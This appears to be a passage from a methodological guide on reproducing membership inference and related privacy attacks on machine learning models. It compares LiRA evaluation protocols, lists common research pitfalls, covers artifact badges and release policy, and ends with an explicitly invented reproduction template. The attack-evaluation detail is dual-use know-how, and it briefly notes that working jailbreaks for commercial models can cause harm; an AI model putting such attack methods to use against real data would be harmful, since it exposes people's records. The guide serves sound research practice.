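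Aerni and colleagues also recommend comparing each defence with a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits each record's influence and adds noise. The original evaluations of the five defences they studied included no DP-SGD model with more than 80% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues reached at least 88% by giving up any meaningful formal privacy guarantee, and their model still protected the canaries better than all five defences. They also found that the original evaluations had underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. All these tests used CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ on other data.

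A reproduction should state which records it attacked. If a paper reports a true positive rate of 4% over a whole dataset and a new study reports 99% on canaries, both results may be correct.

### Protocols for membership inference

In their 2026 study of LiRA, Jebreel and colleagues proposed a protocol with four requirements. Each addresses a different reason an attack may do worse outside the original experiment.

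1. Train the target model with standard measures against overfitting, and start from a pretrained model where possible. This shows whether the attack depends on an overconfident target.
2. Set thresholds using only shadow models and their data. This reveals results that depend on membership labels an outsider wouldn't have.
3. Calculate precision for tests in which members make up 10% of the records or fewer. This reveals results that look good only because half the records were members.
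4. Repeat the attack with different seeds and training variations, then compare the records it identifies. This shows whether a list of exposed people is stable.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* adapts each attack so that researchers can test it with either an auditor's or an outside attacker's thresholds. It also keeps the target's data separate from the attacker's and changes one part of the training pipeline at a time.

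| | Aerni and colleagues | Jebreel and colleagues | Full-pipeline framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records tested | 500 canaries | Ordinary records | Ordinary records |
| Threshold | True labels | Shadow models | Both, reported separately |
| Number of models | 64, each used in turn as the target | 256 | One target and five shadow models |
| Main measures | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at low FPR, precision, overlap between runs | Balanced accuracy, TPR at 0.1% FPR, non-members ruled out while missing 0.1% of members |

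Aerni and colleagues conclude that published tests understate leakage, while Jebreel and colleagues conclude that they overstate it. The two teams mostly answer different questions. Aerni and colleagues ask how exposed the least protected person is, and Jebreel and colleagues ask how reliably an outsider could pick members out of a large population. A hospital deciding whether to publish a model should probably start with the risk to the least protected person, because a low average risk doesn't help a patient whose record is easy to identify.

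The first test should use the paper's original settings rather than either protocol. The stricter protocol should follow as a separate experiment.

Following a protocol doesn't guarantee consistent numbers either. In the framework, an auditor can choose the best threshold for the target model, so they should never do worse than an attacker using the same scores and test records. Yet for a model trained with DP-SGD, the framework lists LiRA's accuracy as 50.03% for the auditor and 54.17% for the attacker. Another table lists the auditor's accuracy as 52.01%. Publishing the score for each record would let others find the cause.

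### Ten pitfalls in security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) provides a broader standard. It describes ten common mistakes and examines 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for them. Most of these papers used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, so the examples below show how the same mistakes can occur in attacks on models.

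| Pitfall | Example in an attack paper |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The researchers test photographs but make claims about medical scans. |
| Label inaccuracy | An automated grader marks useless jailbreak answers as harmful. |
| Data snooping | A reconstruction attack uses private batch statistics that the attacker couldn't obtain. |
| Spurious correlations | The attack separates members from non-members by date. |
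| Biased parameter selection | The researchers choose a threshold on the same records they use to report the result. |
| Inappropriate baseline | They don't compare the attack with one that calls every correctly classified record a member. |
| Inappropriate measure | They report only the AUC but claim that the attack identifies individuals. |
| Base-rate fallacy | They apply precision from a half-member test to a population with few members. |
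| Lab-only evaluation | Every surrogate has the same training recipe as the target. |
| Inappropriate threat model | They test a defence only against attackers who don't know about it. |

All 30 papers had at least three of these problems. Sampling bias affected 90% of them at least partly, and data snooping affected 73%. The papers discussed the problem in only 22% of cases. Two reviewers read each paper, with a third to settle disputes, and their initial ratings agreed well.

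These percentages don't estimate how common the problems are in attack papers, because Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers to cover a range of security topics. They also asked the papers' authors for comments. Only 36% replied, and those who did agreed with 63% of the findings on average.

One of their experiments shows how sampling bias can cause a failed transfer. They tested DREBIN, a malware detector, on harmless apps from Google Play mixed with malware from Chinese app stores. It found 96.4% of the malware, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so someone who checked accuracy alone could have missed the problem. One of the detector's strongest clues for a harmless app was a Google Play web address, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise where an app came from.

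The list is still in use. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, from August 2026, recommends reading it before designing an experiment.

### What conferences require

The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, covers much of what a reproduction needs. The version that Dorseuil and colleagues completed for their paper on the risk to individual records doesn't require authors to release code, but it does require some reasonable way to reproduce the results, such as detailed instructions, a trained model or access to a hosted one.

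Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to questions about data splits, hyperparameters, error bars and computing resources, and justify each answer. Under the guidelines, authors should also explain what their error bars measure and say whether they used more computing than they reported, for example on failed experiments. These questions could prevent many of the mismatches caused by missing settings, but the authors supply the answers, and a "yes" doesn't mean that anyone else has run the code.

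Artifact badges involve outside checks. According to its *Artifacts* page, ACSAC 2024 encouraged authors with accepted papers to submit code and data but didn't require it. The conference gave badges at three levels.

| What the badge certifies | Papers in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The code is permanently available under an open licence | 7 |
| Reviewers have also examined the code | 17 |
| An independent party has regenerated the results | 29 |

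A membership inference attack on fine-tuned language models has a middle-level badge. The badge is evidence that the released code is worth trying, but it doesn't certify the published success rate.

USENIX Security, ACM CCS, NDSS and IEEE S&P each set their own rules, which can change every year. Authors should check the current call for papers to see what is compulsory, and anyone relying on a badge should look up what it meant in the year the paper was published. The 2019 checklist, the privacy protocols and the list of ten pitfalls are only advice unless a conference adopts them.

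### Objections and replies

Critics often complain that reviewers award artifact badges to code that runs, even when the experiment is unrealistic. For example, a membership inference attack on a language model may score well only because the non-member texts are newer than the member texts. A reviewer who reruns the code will get the same high score and can correctly award even the highest badge.

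This limits what the badge means, but working code still makes the flaw easier to find, because another researcher can replace the non-members with a random sample and see whether the attack still succeeds. Conferences could make the limit clearer by printing the reproduced claim, such as "84% accuracy on this dataset with these non-members", beside the badge.

Familiar benchmarks can also make reviewers less careful. At the 2022 seminar, Apruzzese argued that papers using well-known datasets often give few details about how their authors collected or processed the data, because everyone assumes they already know. He said top conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly for missing dataset details, although these were in the appendix. This is one person's experience, but his point fits the widely varying membership inference results on CIFAR-100.

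Full release can conflict with safety. Code that attacks a public image dataset gives criminals little new ability, but a working jailbreak for a popular commercial model can do harm within hours. In its guidelines, NeurIPS asks authors to consider misuse and suggests controlled access for high-risk models and data. Carlini and colleagues strongly favour releasing code and models, but they were writing about defences. Their principle that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy doesn't require researchers to publish every working attack immediately.

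A reasonable compromise is to release the scoring code, the full settings and a version of the attack for an open model, and to give the dangerous prompts only to the model provider and approved researchers. An artifact committee can also test private material without publishing it. Restricting access slows independent reproduction, so the paper should list what is missing and how to request it.

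Computing time is a harder problem, because a rule that every reproduction must train as many models as the original would exclude many universities. If one model takes 30 minutes to train on a graphics card, 64 models take 32 hours, 256 take 128 hours and 20,000 take 10,000 hours. Dorseuil and colleagues used 200 shadow models and 16 targets for each of eight combinations of dataset and architecture, or 1,728 models in all.

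Sharing trained models helps most, because other people can then test the attack without retraining them. Aerni and colleagues, for example, thank a colleague for providing models. Canaries reduce the number of models needed for an audit, and Dorseuil and colleagues' method can suggest, without any shadow models, which records to examine. A small reproduction is still useful if researchers report how many models they used and don't treat a weaker result as proof that the original was wrong.

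### A reporting template

The template below is filled in for an invented reproduction of a LiRA experiment. Its two columns show information missing from the original paper as clearly as changes made in the reproduction.

| Item | Original paper | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | LiRA finds 8.0% of members at 0.1% FPR | Same claim |
| Kind of reproduction | – | Reimplementation, because no code was available |
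| Dataset | CIFAR-10, 50,000 training images | Same files, with checksums saved |
| Split rule | Random half are members | Random 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members for each model, with lists saved |
| Target model | ResNet-18, 100 epochs, flips and crops | Same |
| Training and test accuracy | 99.9% and 92.0% | 99.2% and 92.4% |
| Generalisation gap | 7.9 points | 6.8 points |
| Training and test loss | Not reported | 0.031 and 0.279 |
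| Loss ratio | Not reported | 9.0 |
| Attacker's access | Output probabilities, 18 queries per image | Same |
| Shadow models | 256 | 64 |
| Threshold rule | Target's true labels | Same for the main result; shadow models for a second result |
| Seeds | One run, seed not reported | Targets 1 to 5; attack rebuilt once on target 1 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 8.0% | 5.1%, 4.6%, 5.6%, 4.9% and 5.3%; mean 5.1%, standard deviation 0.4 points |
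| Result with shadow-model thresholds | Not reported | TPR 5.0%, FPR reached 0.12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 61.2%; the gap formula gives 53.4% |
| Precision if 1% are members | Not reported | 34%, from the mean TPR at 0.1% FPR |
| Overlap between the two attacks on target 1 | Not reported | Jaccard index 48% |
| Negative control | Not reported | 50.2% balanced accuracy on two groups of non-members |
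| Departures from the original | – | Fewer shadow models, to save time; newer software; batch size guessed as 128 |
| Effect of the guess | – | With a batch size of 512, the TPR on target 1 fell from 5.1% to 4.7% |
| Computing | Not reported | 198 models at 30 minutes each, plus 6 hours of failed runs |
| Released material | Paper only | Code, container, trained models, membership lists and scores for each record |
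| Conclusion | – | The attack works but finds about two-thirds as many members. A single new run would usually give 3.9% to 6.3%, so variation between runs probably doesn't explain the gap. Fewer shadow models or a less overconfident target might. |
| Next step | – | Ask the authors for the original model or its training loss, then repeat the attack with 256 shadow models |
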